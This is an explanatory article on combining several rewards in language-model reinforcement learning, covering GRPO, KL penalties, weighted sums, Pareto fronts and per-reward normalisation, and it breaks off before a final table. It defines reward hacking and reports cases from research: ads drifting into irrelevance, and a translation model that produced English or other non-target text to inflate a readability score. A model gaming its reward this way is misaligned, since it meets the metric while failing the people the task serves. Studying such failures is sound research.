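# Combining several rewards in language-model reinforcement learning, and what over-optimising one of them costs

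## Rewards, proxies and the training loop

A language model first learns to write by predicting the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers then train it further to fit its answers to some purpose. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers who want several qualities at once usually score each quality separately and then combine these separate scores, called reward components.

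*RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a system that the Chinese search company Baidu uses to write the text of search ads. The text has to be accurate and generate sales, and it has to vary because people stop responding to a line they have seen many times. The paper first formulates this as a constrained problem, in which the system maximises sales while keeping quality and diversity above set thresholds. Because that problem is hard to solve directly at scale, Wang and colleagues instead train the model to maximise a single reward, f(sales, quality, diversity).

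The constraints rule out an inaccurate ad, however well it would sell. If a single reward replaces them, high enough predicted sales can make up for some inaccuracy, depending on the choice of f. Combining three qualities into one number usually sets how much of one makes up for a loss in another, whether or not anyone chose that trade-off deliberately.

### One training step

Rewards are combined into a single number because of how training works. The model being trained, called the policy, is treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts its survey of the field from one objective, the expected reward, which is the average of the rewards that responses earn, weighted by how likely the policy is to produce each response. The score a given text deserves stays fixed during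 training, so training can only move probability from some texts to others. This requires a direction and an amount for each text, and a signed number gives both. Separate updates for accuracy and for sales would not avoid the problem, because both would change the same model parameters and the changes would add up.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the algorithm Baidu uses; *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical reasoning. A step begins with a batch of prompts. Take one of them: a search for waterproof hiking boots, together with the shop's product page. The policy writes several ads for it, differing because the model samples its words at random from its own probabilities. (*DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, Wang and colleagues five.) The scoring procedure gives each ad its reward. The algorithm then turns rewards into advantages, where the advantage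 of a response is how much better it scored than the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four ads score 0.75, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.35. Their mean is 0.50 and their standard deviation is 0.15.

| Ad | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 | +1.67 |
| 2 | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0.35 | −0.15 | −1.00 |

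*OR Else* (2026) points out that the figures depend on the convention used to compute the standard deviation. The table divides the summed squares by four; dividing by three, a common alternative, shrinks the advantages to 1.44, −0.29, −0.29 and −0.87. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all four scores are equal. In that case, all four advantages are zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

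Finally, the algorithm updates the policy by raising the probability of ad 1 and lowering that of the other three, each in proportion to its advantage. To limit the size of the change, it stops pushing a token's probability once that probability has moved more than a set fraction from its old value in the intended direction. The loop then repeats with new prompts and the slightly changed policy.

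The advantages depend only on how the four scores compare with one another, so adding 0.2 to every score would leave them unchanged. In the basic version, every token of a response receives the same advantage, which is 1.67 for ad 1. If ad 1 scored highest because of a strong opening phrase but ends with a dubious claim about the boots, the update makes both the phrase and the claim more likely.

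Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO builds on, gets its baseline from a second network, the value model, which learns during training to predict the reward still to come at each token. This lets PPO give each token a different advantage, but it requires training and storing another model roughly the size of the policy.

### The charge for moving away from the start

Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from something that already writes well, and developers want to keep most of that. They therefore hold on to a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage, the reference policy, and charge the trained policy for departing from it. The measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the charge is the KL penalty:

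objective = expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

To estimate the divergence, one samples text from the trained policy and averages the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under that policy to its probability under the reference policy. If the two policies agree everywhere, the average is zero. It grows quickly when the trained policy often produces text that the reference policy would hardly ever produce. A token whose probability has risen from 1 per cent to 50 per cent contributes the natural logarithm of 50, about 3.9. *DeepSeekMath* sets β to 0.04, which makes the penalty for that token about 0.16.

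The coefficient β scales the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, and a smaller one leaves it freer to increase reward, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. PPO conventionally subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token before computing advantages. GRPO adds it to the training objective separately, so it isn't divided by the group's standard deviation. Lambert notes that many teams now omit the penalty when training models to reason on checkable problems.

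The penalty is a crude safeguard because it measures only how far the distribution has moved. It penalises a move toward better ads as much as an equally large move toward worse ones.

### Where the scores come from

Some rewards are simple programs. In mathematics, a verifier compares the model's final answer with the known one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the standard form, in which the reward is 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 otherwise. Baidu's system uses rules for the simpler requirements of an ad. The text must fall within a range of lengths and follow a set format, and it loses reward for blacklisted words and for phrases that appear too often across the generated ads.

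Most qualities have no such test. For these, developers can train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. They usually train it on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better, and assume that the probability of the first response being preferred to the second depends only on the difference between their scores (the Bradley–Terry model). They then fit the reward model so that its scores make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The preferences generally come from people comparing two answers, but they can come from other sources.

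A developer can also ask a capable language model to grade the response against written criteria, without specially training it to do so. Wang and colleagues use such a judge to assess an ad's meaning, which a word list cannot measure.

Finally, some rewards come from predictors fitted to user behaviour. Advertising was an early user of these. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023), a survey, credits Hughes and colleagues with pioneering the approach in 2019, when they used a click predictor's output to reward an ad-writing model. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) uses click-through rate as the sole objective and counts an ad as successful if it beats the human-written text for the same item in live testing. These predictors are not sharply distinct from ordinary reward models. At Meta, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in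 *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, built about seven million preference pairs from old Facebook ads that differed only in their body text, labelled the ad with more clicks per view as the better one, and fitted a standard reward model to the pairs. Each "preference" sums up the behaviour of thousands of people, none of whom compared the two texts.

### Clicks, conversions and why training uses predictions

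An online ad works in stages. Someone sees it (an impression), may click, and after clicking may do what the advertiser hopes for, such as buying the product (a conversion). Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Entire Space Multi-Task Model*, define three rates on this sequence. The click-through rate (CTR) is the share of impressions that lead to a click. The conversion rate (CVR) is the share of clicks that lead to a conversion. The click-through conversion rate (CTCVR) is the share of impressions that lead to both, and so

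CTCVR = CTR × CVR

Their records from the recommendation system of Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, contain 8.95 billion impressions, 324 million clicks and 1.774 million conversions. That makes a CTR of 3.6 per cent, a CVR of 0.55 per cent and a CTCVR of 0.02 per cent, or roughly one conversion for every 5,000 impressions. Jiang and colleagues use "conversion rate" to mean conversions per impression, which is called CTCVR here.

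CTCVR is closer than CTR to what an advertiser pays for, since an ad can attract many clicks from people who buy nothing. But no one can measure it inside a training loop, because an ad the policy has just written has had no impressions. Showing the ad to real users would not help much, because conversions are so rare. At Taobao's rate, a standard sample-size calculation gives about eight million impressions for each of two ads to detect reliably that one converts 10 per cent better than the other, and training compares thousands of ads. Conversions also come hours or even weeks after the first interaction, according to *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025). Until then, a sale that will happen looks the same in the records as one that never will. Anyone fitting a predictor must therefore choose between recent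 data with incomplete outcomes and complete data that are out of date, as *MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) describes.

So the training reward is a prediction. Baidu's predictor takes the user's query, information about the ad and the ad's text, and immediately returns an estimated CTCVR. It learned from ads that people had already seen, but during the language model's training it will have to score newly written ones.

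Shown two texts from ads outside its training data, the Facebook reward model picked the one with more clicks about 57 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. That was enough to be useful. In a ten-week trial with nearly 35,000 advertisers, Jiang and colleagues found that the language model they had trained on this reward raised click-through rates by 6.7 per cent over one that only imitated curated ads. A weak predictor can still favour better texts on average, but optimising too far for its scores causes problems.

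### Proxies and over-optimisation

A proxy is a measurable score that developers use in place of the thing they want. Developers often use one proxy to stand in for another. Jiang and colleagues wanted to raise conversions, but conversion data were too sparse and noisy, so they chose clicks instead and trained on a model's prediction of which text would get more clicks. Each proxy can introduce its own error. Even if the model had predicted clicks perfectly, more clicks might not have meant more purchases.

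Over-optimisation is training on a proxy past the point where the true objective it stands for stops improving and starts to fall. In the definition Lambert quotes, the true objective will "get better, then get worse" while the proxy keeps rising. In the Facebook project, PPO reliably increased the reward model's score, but after a certain number of steps the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues therefore chose an earlier version of the model, using a second reward model and some human ratings.

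It is useful to distinguish reward hacking from over-optimisation, though many authors treat them as the same thing. Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way that does not achieve the designer's purpose, for instance by repeating a rare token that the reward model happens to score highly. The term describes how the score went up, and reward hacking can occur in the first hour of training. Over-optimisation describes how two measures change over time, and it may involve no identifiable trick, only a slow drift toward text that the predictor slightly overrates.

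Neither is the same as overfitting, though the graphs look alike. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, as scored by the same measure. Over-optimisation is a gap between two measures, and it can appear even when the data stay the same. An over-optimised ad writer may get as high a predicted conversion rate on new products as on the old ones, because it has become good at producing text the predictor rates highly. Testing on new prompts, the usual check for overfitting, would therefore miss the problem.

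The distinction blurs at one point, because the reward model is itself fitted to a sample of preferences, and part of what the policy exploits may be overfitting to that sample. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who split their preference data in half and fitted a reward model to each half. Training the policy against one reward model raised the scores from both up to about 150,000 training samples, after which gains on the first mostly did not carry over to the second. A second reward model can expose errors that come from the sample, but not a bias that both halves of the data share, such as a general preference for long answers.

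When there are several reward components, a fall in one doesn't necessarily mean that something has gone wrong. Suppose version A of the ad writer scores 0.90 on accuracy and 0.20 on predicted conversion, version B scores 0.80 and 0.30, and version C scores 0.75 and 0.25. B beats C on both, so there is no reason to choose C. The scores alone aren't enough to choose between A and B, because each is better on one component. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes like A and B, in which no component can rise without another falling. Going from A to B gives up some accuracy for higher predicted conversion, which an advertiser might reasonably accept. But if B's real conversion rate is no higher than A's, B has lost accuracy without gaining conversions, and a plot of the two training scores would still show it on the front.

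## The weighted sum and what its weights mean

The simplest way to combine reward components is to multiply each one by a weight and add the results:

R = Σ wᵢrᵢ = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here rᵢ is a response's score on component i, and wᵢ is the weight the designer gives that component. This weighted sum is called linear scalarisation. According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most studies that train language models for several objectives reduce the rewards to one number, and a sum with fixed weights is one of the standard ways to do it.

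### Weights as exchange rates

Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and predicted conversion a weight of 0.4. An ad that loses 0.1 on accuracy loses 0.06 on the sum, and its predicted conversion has to rise by 0.15 to offset this. The ratio of the weights, 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, is therefore an exchange rate. The designer will give up one unit of accuracy only for at least 1.5 units of predicted conversion.

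Of the two versions of the ad writer on the Pareto front, one scores 0.90 on accuracy and 0.20 on predicted conversion, and the other scores 0.80 and 0.30. With weights of 0.6 on accuracy and 0.4 on conversion, their sums are 0.62 and 0.60, so the more accurate version ranks higher. Swapping the weights gives 0.48 and 0.50, so the other version ranks higher. With equal weights, they tie at 0.55.

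A weighted sum trades one reward against another at the same rate, whatever their scores. A fall in accuracy from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the total by as much as a fall from 0.3 to 0.2, so the sum cannot enforce a minimum standard as gates and constraints can.

The rate also depends on the units of the scores. A careful ad might have an accuracy of 0.90 and a predicted CTCVR of 0.0002 (about Taobao's), while a pushy ad has an accuracy of 0.80 and twice the predicted CTCVR. Accuracy and predicted CTCVR each have a weight of 1. The table shows what happens when an engineer changes only the unit of the predicted CTCVR.

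| Unit of predicted CTCVR | Sum for the careful ad | Sum for the pushy ad | Higher sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of impressions | 0.9002 | 0.8004 | Careful |
| Per cent of impressions | 0.92 | 0.84 | Careful |
| Conversions per 1,000 impressions | 1.10 | 1.20 | Pushy |

Doubling the conversion rate is worth 0.0002 units of accuracy in the first row, which is practically nothing, and 0.2 units in the last. The weights are the same in both rows, but the change of unit has made a conversion worth 1,000 times as much accuracy. To keep the original trade-off, the engineer would have to divide the weight on conversions by 1,000.

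Equal weights are therefore not neutral. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, follow a common convention in which the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and they assume that the developer already knows them. This convention doesn't correct for differences in units, since weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would rank the two ads in each row of the table just as weights of 1 and 1 do. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, name sensitivity to scale as a main weakness of the weighted sum and say that developers have to retune the weights for every task. They add that rewards differ in distribution and calibration. The same difference in score may mean a large difference in quality under one reward model and a small one under another, which the formula doesn't show.

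### The optimum under a KL penalty

If the objective is only the weighted sum of rewards, only the ratios of the weights matter, because doubling every weight doesn't change how responses rank. If the objective also includes a KL penalty, the overall size of the weights matters too, because it sets how much the rewards count relative to staying close to the reference policy.

One can see exactly how by solving for the best policy. For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives to response y, and π_ref(y) the probability under the reference policy. The objective is

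J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where both sums run over all possible responses. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a short derivation. Since R(y) equals β log exp(R(y)/β), the two sums merge into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution, except that it need not add up to one. Let Z be its total over all responses. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution, and writing out the weighted sum in place of R gives

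π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( Σ wᵢrᵢ(y) / β ) / Z

In terms of this distribution the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π\*)

Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when π = π\*, which is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(weighted score / β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

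*EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula using Lagrange multipliers. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to work in control theory by Todorov and by Kappen in the 2000s. It adds that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered the formula on their own.

Comparing two responses makes the role of the weights plain, because Z cancels:

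π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) × exp( (R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β )

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write either of two ads, the first ad scores 0.1 higher on the weighted sum, and β is 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*. The best policy is then exp(0.1/0.04), or about 12, times as likely to write the first ad as the second. Doubling every weight raises the score difference to 0.2 and the likelihood ratio to exp(5), or about 148. Halving β to 0.02 and leaving the weights alone has the same effect on the likelihood ratio. In general, the best policy depends on the weights and β only through the values of wᵢ/β.

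Under the convention that weights add up to one, a developer who adds a third component has to shrink the first two weights to make room for it. This also weakens both of those rewards relative to the KL penalty. The ratio between their weights stays the same, but the policy will move less far to increase either reward.

Whether the total of the weights matters depends on how the developer writes the KL penalty. In the formulation of Ghari and colleagues, each component can have its own KL penalty inside the sum, so doubling the weights also doubles the penalty, and only the ratios between weights matter. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes any common factor from the advantages, so doubling every weight does not strengthen the reward there either. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) cautions that PPO and GRPO optimise substitutes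 that only approximate the objective above. The formula gives the best policy for the exact objective, but a finite training run may never reach that policy.

Because the exponential of a sum is a product, the optimum for several rewards also splits into parts. Liang and colleagues derive a version of this with an extra penalty for responses that fail on any one reward. Without that extra term, and with weights that add up to one, the best policy for the weighted sum is proportional to

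π₁\*(y)^w₁ × π₂\*(y)^w₂ × …

where πᵢ\* is the policy that would be best if component i were the only reward. In other words, it is a weighted geometric mean of the single-reward policies, with the weights as exponents.

### What a weighted sum can reach

Consider three possible ads for one search, labelled afresh and scored on two components, say accuracy and appeal.

| Ad | Accuracy | Appeal | Weighted sum, with weight w on accuracy and 1 − w on appeal |
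|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | w |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

C is the only ad that scores above zero on both components, and neither A nor B beats it on both. Considered as single responses, all three are on the Pareto front. But no weights select C. For any w, either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so A or B always scores higher than C's 0.4. If C had scored 0.6 on both components, it would have won for every w between 0.4 and 0.6.

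Examples like this lie behind a common claim about weighted sums. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that fixed weights provably fail to capture the non-convex parts of a Pareto front, where the front bends inward, and give this as a reason to change the weights during training. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the limitation well established. The geometry behind it is sound. On a plot of the achievable outcomes with one component on each axis, all outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximising the sum moves that line outward to the last point where it still touches the achievable set, and that point can never be at the bottom of a dent.

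But training selects a policy rather than a single ad, and the objective uses the policy's average scores. A policy that writes A half the time and B the other half averages 0.5 on both accuracy and appeal, which is higher than C on both. C is therefore not on the front once mixtures are allowed, and the weighted sum correctly excludes it.

The same reasoning shows that the set of achievable average scores has no dents anywhere. If a coin toss before each response decides which of two policies writes it, the combination is itself a policy. Its expected scores lie on the straight line between those of the two policies, at a point that depends on the coin's bias. The set therefore contains the whole line between any two of its points, which means it is convex. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for the harder case in which a policy takes a sequence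 of actions and moves through different states. They observe that researchers had believed the opposite for more than a decade, and had thought weighted sums too weak mainly for that reason. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, go further and show that the set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and a finite number of corners, and that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the weighted sum for some set of positive weights.

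The claim that a weighted sum can miss Pareto-optimal policies does hold for deterministic policies, which always give the same response to the same prompt. Qiu and colleagues construct an example with four options. One of them scores 0.65 and 0.30 on the two rewards and is Pareto-optimal, but it never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Language models sample their responses, so the claim does not apply to them.

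Lu, Wang and colleagues also support their claim by arguing that the mapping from a model's parameters to its expected scores is highly non-linear. This is true, and it can keep gradient-based training from finding the best policy for a given set of weights. A particular network trained for a limited number of steps may also reach only part of the convex set, and that part may not be convex. Changing the weights during training may well help with these problems, but it would be correcting for imperfect optimisation, and the theorem about all stochastic policies would still hold.

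The first of two remaining problems is that users see individual responses, not averages. Half the people shown the mixture get an accurate but unappealing ad, and the other half get an appealing but inaccurate one. Even if a fourth ad scored 0.5 on both components, a weighted sum with equal weights would give the same average score for showing it to everyone as for alternating between A and B. An average therefore cannot express an advertiser's requirement that every ad be reasonably accurate.

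A weighted sum also has a problem where the front is flat. In the example, the front is the straight line from A to B. With equal weights, A, B and all their mixtures have the same sum of 0.5, so the objective does not favour any of them. The best policy writes only A at w = 0.51 and only B at w = 0.49. A designer who wants a 70/30 mixture cannot specify it through the weights. Lu, Herman and Yu point out that on such a polytope almost all weights lead to a corner. The exceptions are useless in practice, because a tiny error in the weights sends the policy to a corner, and even the exact weights do not determine which mixture results.

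Their remedy is to add a strongly concave term to the reward, which rounds off the flat faces. A KL penalty does this too. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that, with this penalty, each set of weights has exactly one best policy. That policy is Pareto-optimal if each objective includes the penalty. The next table applies the formula for π\* to the three ads, assuming that the reference policy writes each a third of the time. The entries are rounded percentages of A, B and C.

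| Weight on accuracy | No penalty | β = 0.04 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Any mixture of A and B | 48 / 48 / 4 | 36 / 36 / 28 |
| 0.52 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 71 / 26 / 4 | 38 / 34 / 28 |
| 0.55 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 90 / 7 / 2 | 41 / 32 / 28 |
| 0.60 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 99 / 1 / 1 | 45 / 27 / 27 |

A small β makes it possible to select mixtures, but the result is very sensitive to the weight. The policy shifts most of the way from an even split to nearly pure A between weights of 0.50 and 0.55. A large β makes the change smoother, but the policy hardly moves from its starting point. C now keeps some probability, but only because the reference policy already produced it.

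### How developers set the weights

Many developers choose the weights by hand. Lu, Wang and colleagues did this for their baselines, so their results show its effect. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems with three rewards, each 0 or 1, for correctness, conciseness and clear layout. These are the results with GRPO, averaged over the best checkpoints of each run.

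| Weights (accuracy, conciseness, clarity) | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.832 | 701 | 0.962 |
| 0.334, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.832 | 687 | 0.935 |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.837 | 650 | 0.970 |

Halving the weight on accuracy did not reduce accuracy. Responses did get shorter as the weight on conciseness increased, but clarity fell when its own weight rose from 0.25 to 0.333, then recovered when that weight rose further. Under REINFORCE, an older algorithm, the lowest weight on accuracy did produce the lowest accuracy, 0.778 against 0.789 for the highest weight. Differences of about a point could easily be noise. The weights express which trade-offs the designer would accept, but how much one component falls as another improves depends on whether they conflict, and brevity and accuracy conflict little if the model can achieve both at once. Kong,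 Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization*, make the general point that performance does not vary linearly with the weights, and that a developer whose preferences change has to train again from scratch.

A more systematic method sets the weights so that the rewards' units don't matter. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, trained a small model to summarise sets of related documents, such as several news articles on one event. One reward measured how well the summary's topics matched those of the sources. The other penalised summaries for missing a target length, because some in early trials had run to five times that length. The researchers measured each reward's standard deviation on about 5 per cent of the training set and used one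 over that number as the reward's weight. They then doubled the topic weight, because they cared most about topics, and rescaled the weights to add up to one.

In a made-up example, the topic reward has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the length reward has one of 0.20. The initial weights are the reciprocals, 20 and 5. Doubling the first gives 40 and 5, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.89 and 0.11. Much of the gap between the final weights compensates for the different spreads. A change of one standard deviation moves the sum by 0.044 for topic match and 0.022 for length, which is the intended ratio of two to one. If the length reward were reported in units ten times smaller, its standard deviation would be ten times larger and its weight before rescaling ten times smaller, so the effective exchange rate would not change.

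This method sets the trade-off between rewards in units of their standard deviations, which depend on the model's current output. If nearly all summaries already have about the right length, the length reward varies little, and the method gives it a large weight for that reason alone. The standard deviations will also change as the model learns, so weights fixed at the start will no longer match them. The method still relies on the designer's judgement for the factor of two, which Li and colleagues chose by its results on a development set. When they later added a third reward, for overlap with a human-written summary, they gave it the same weight as the topic reward.

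A developer who can do several training runs can put off choosing the weights by sweeping them, which means training one policy for each of several settings, plotting the results and picking the one they prefer. Judging outcomes is easier than deciding in advance how much of one reward to trade for another.

A sweep over evenly spaced weights can cover the front poorly, as the table of the three ads shows. At β = 0.04, weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would produce two policies that write almost only B, two that write almost only A, and one in between. Jiang, Huang and Chen work out how fast the outcome moves along the front as the weight changes. For a single prompt, the speed is the variance of the difference between the two rewards under the current policy, divided by β, times a factor that depends only on the weight. Where a policy mixes responses that are good in different ways, the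 variance is large, and a small change in the weight moves the outcome a lot. Near the ends, where almost all responses are of one kind, changing the weight has almost no effect.

Their method partly trains a policy at each of several evenly spaced weights, measures the distances between neighbouring outcomes, adjusts the weights to make those distances more equal, and continues training. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with one reward model for quality, another for factual faithfulness, and a β of 0.05. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring policies was 5.9 times the smallest. Adjusting the weights reduced that ratio to 2.9 on average, but its standard deviation across evaluation batches was 5.4, so it is very uncertain. The standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, a steadier measure, fell from 0.65 to 0.30. Each policy still needs its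 own training run, so for a large model it may be practical to train only two or three.

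## How normalisation changes the weights in effect

The weights in a sum set how much of one reward makes up for a loss in another, but they do not alone determine how strongly each reward affects training. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and predicted conversion a weight of 0.4, and all four ads in a group score 0.90 on accuracy. Accuracy then adds 0.54 to every total. Because GRPO only compares responses within a group, predicted conversion alone determines which ads become more likely, despite its smaller weight.

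### Influence follows spread

Most groups are less extreme, but the same thing happens by degrees. Let R be the summed reward, with each weight already multiplied into its component Rᵢ, and let σ be the standard deviation of R within the group. The advantage is then a sum of one term per component:

A = (R − mean R) / σ = Σ (Rᵢ − mean Rᵢ) / σ

All the terms share one denominator, so a component whose scores differ widely contributes large terms, and one whose scores barely differ contributes small ones. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a component's influence by its correlation with the advantage. Their Theorem 1 is

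Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ)

where σᵢ is the component's own standard deviation and Xᵢ is the sum of its covariances with the other components. The theorem assumes an unlimited number of responses per prompt. In a real group of eight or so, the formula holds for that group's own statistics, which fluctuate from one group to the next.

If the components are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and each component's correlation with the advantage is σᵢ/σ. Take two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their variances add up to 26, so σ is about 5.10, and the correlations are 1/5.10 = 0.20 and 5/5.10 = 0.98. The less variable reward accounts for 4 per cent of the advantage's variance and the more variable one for 96 per cent, so training on this sum is close to training on the more variable reward alone.

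Positive covariances between rewards soften the effect. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) construct a group with three rewards, one of which varies about nine times as much as the others and accounts for 91 per cent of the total variance. The two small rewards have a correlation of 0.98 with each other. With these numbers, Theorem 1 gives a correlation with the advantage of 0.98 for the large reward and 0.31 for each small one. Without the covariances, the correlation for each small reward would be only 0.11.

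The imbalance comes from adding rewards with different spreads. GRPO's division by σ does not cause it, because dividing every advantage in a group by the same number leaves the proportions between components unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues prove that the correlations take the same form in Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but skips the division.

Dividing by σ does change how much a reward counts on one prompt compared with another. On a prompt where both rewards in the example vary, the small reward's contribution to the advantage has a standard deviation of 0.20. On a prompt where the large reward is the same for every response, σ falls to 1 and the standard deviation of the small reward's contribution rises to 1. The small reward therefore counts five times as much on that prompt, even though its weight is the same.

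MO-GRPO, the method Ichihara and colleagues propose, normalises each reward separately and adds the results:

A = Σ (Rᵢ − mean Rᵢ) / σᵢ

With K uncorrelated rewards, each now has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 when K is 2. The rewards' units don't matter, as with the weights that Li and colleagues set from standard deviations. Li and colleagues measured the standard deviations once, before training, whereas MO-GRPO recalculates them for every group.

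### Readable Japanese with no Japanese in it

Ichihara and colleagues tested the method on English-to-Japanese translation, with three small models and two rewards. BLEURT, a learned metric, scores how well a translation matches a human reference. jReadability scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. On the test texts, readability scores varied 2 to 3.5 times as much as BLEURT scores, so the theorem predicts that readability will dominate. As a held-out measure, GPT-4o-mini compared each translation with the untrained model's version, considering both accuracy and readability.

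| Model | Training | BLEURT | Readability | Judge's preference over untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50% |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50% |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

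GRPO raised readability and lowered BLEURT on all three models. For Llama, this happened because it stopped writing Japanese. In one example it gave a simplified English version of the source sentence, which scored 0.99 on readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. The MO-GRPO model's Japanese translation of the same text scored 0.40 and 0.69. The judge still preferred GRPO's output to the untrained model's for Sarashina and Qwen, so only Llama ended up worse than it began.

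Another experiment trained a Llama model to translate into Chinese, using a different readability score. Before training, a language detector classed 14.7 per cent of the model's outputs as not Chinese. GRPO raised the figure to 68.7 per cent and Dr. GRPO to 70.7 per cent, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6 per cent. The judge preferred GRPO's translations to the untrained model's 33.2 per cent of the time, and preferred MO-GRPO's 71.7 per cent of the time.

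The researchers then added a large penalty for non-Chinese text to the readability reward. GRPO's share of non-Chinese output fell to 1.2 per cent and its judge score rose to 71.5, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0. So most of the damage came from readability scores that were high for text in the wrong language. The imbalance made that flaw harmful because it left BLEURT too little influence to restrain the policy. Using fixed standard deviations, measured beforehand on older translation data, also prevented the hacking, which suggests that choosing a sensible scale matters more than recomputing it for every group.

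### GDPO and the lost distinctions

In *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the same formula while addressing a different problem. Suppose a group has two responses, and each can earn 0 or 1 on each of two rewards. If one response earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the totals are (0, 1). If the better response earns both rewards, the totals are (0, 2). GRPO gives both groups advantages of (−0.71, 0.71), using a standard deviation that divides by one less than the group size. Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that earning both rewards should produce a stronger signal than earning one.

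GDPO normalises each reward separately, then adds the results, optionally with weights. In the (0, 2) group, each reward contributes ±0.71, so the advantages are ±1.41. In the (0, 1) group, one reward is constant and contributes nothing, so the advantages are ±0.71. GDPO then normalises the advantages again over the whole batch of prompts, which keeps their size from growing with the number of rewards.

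With only two responses, normalising each reward separately changes how much a group counts but not the ranking within it. In larger groups it can also change the ranking. Suppose one response of four is correct but badly formatted, two are well formatted but wrong, and one is neither correct nor well formatted. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO treats the first three alike. Separate normalisation, using standard deviations that divide by the group size, gives 0.73 to the correct response, 0.42 to each well-formatted one and −1.58 to the last. The correct response scores highest because correctness was rarer than good formatting in this group.

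The same collapse can still happen within a single reward. If two responses score 0.50 and 0.51 on a graded reward, normalising that reward separately gives them the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1.

To test GDPO, Liu, Dong and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, sampling four responses per question. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3. The table gives averages over five runs on a public benchmark of tool use.

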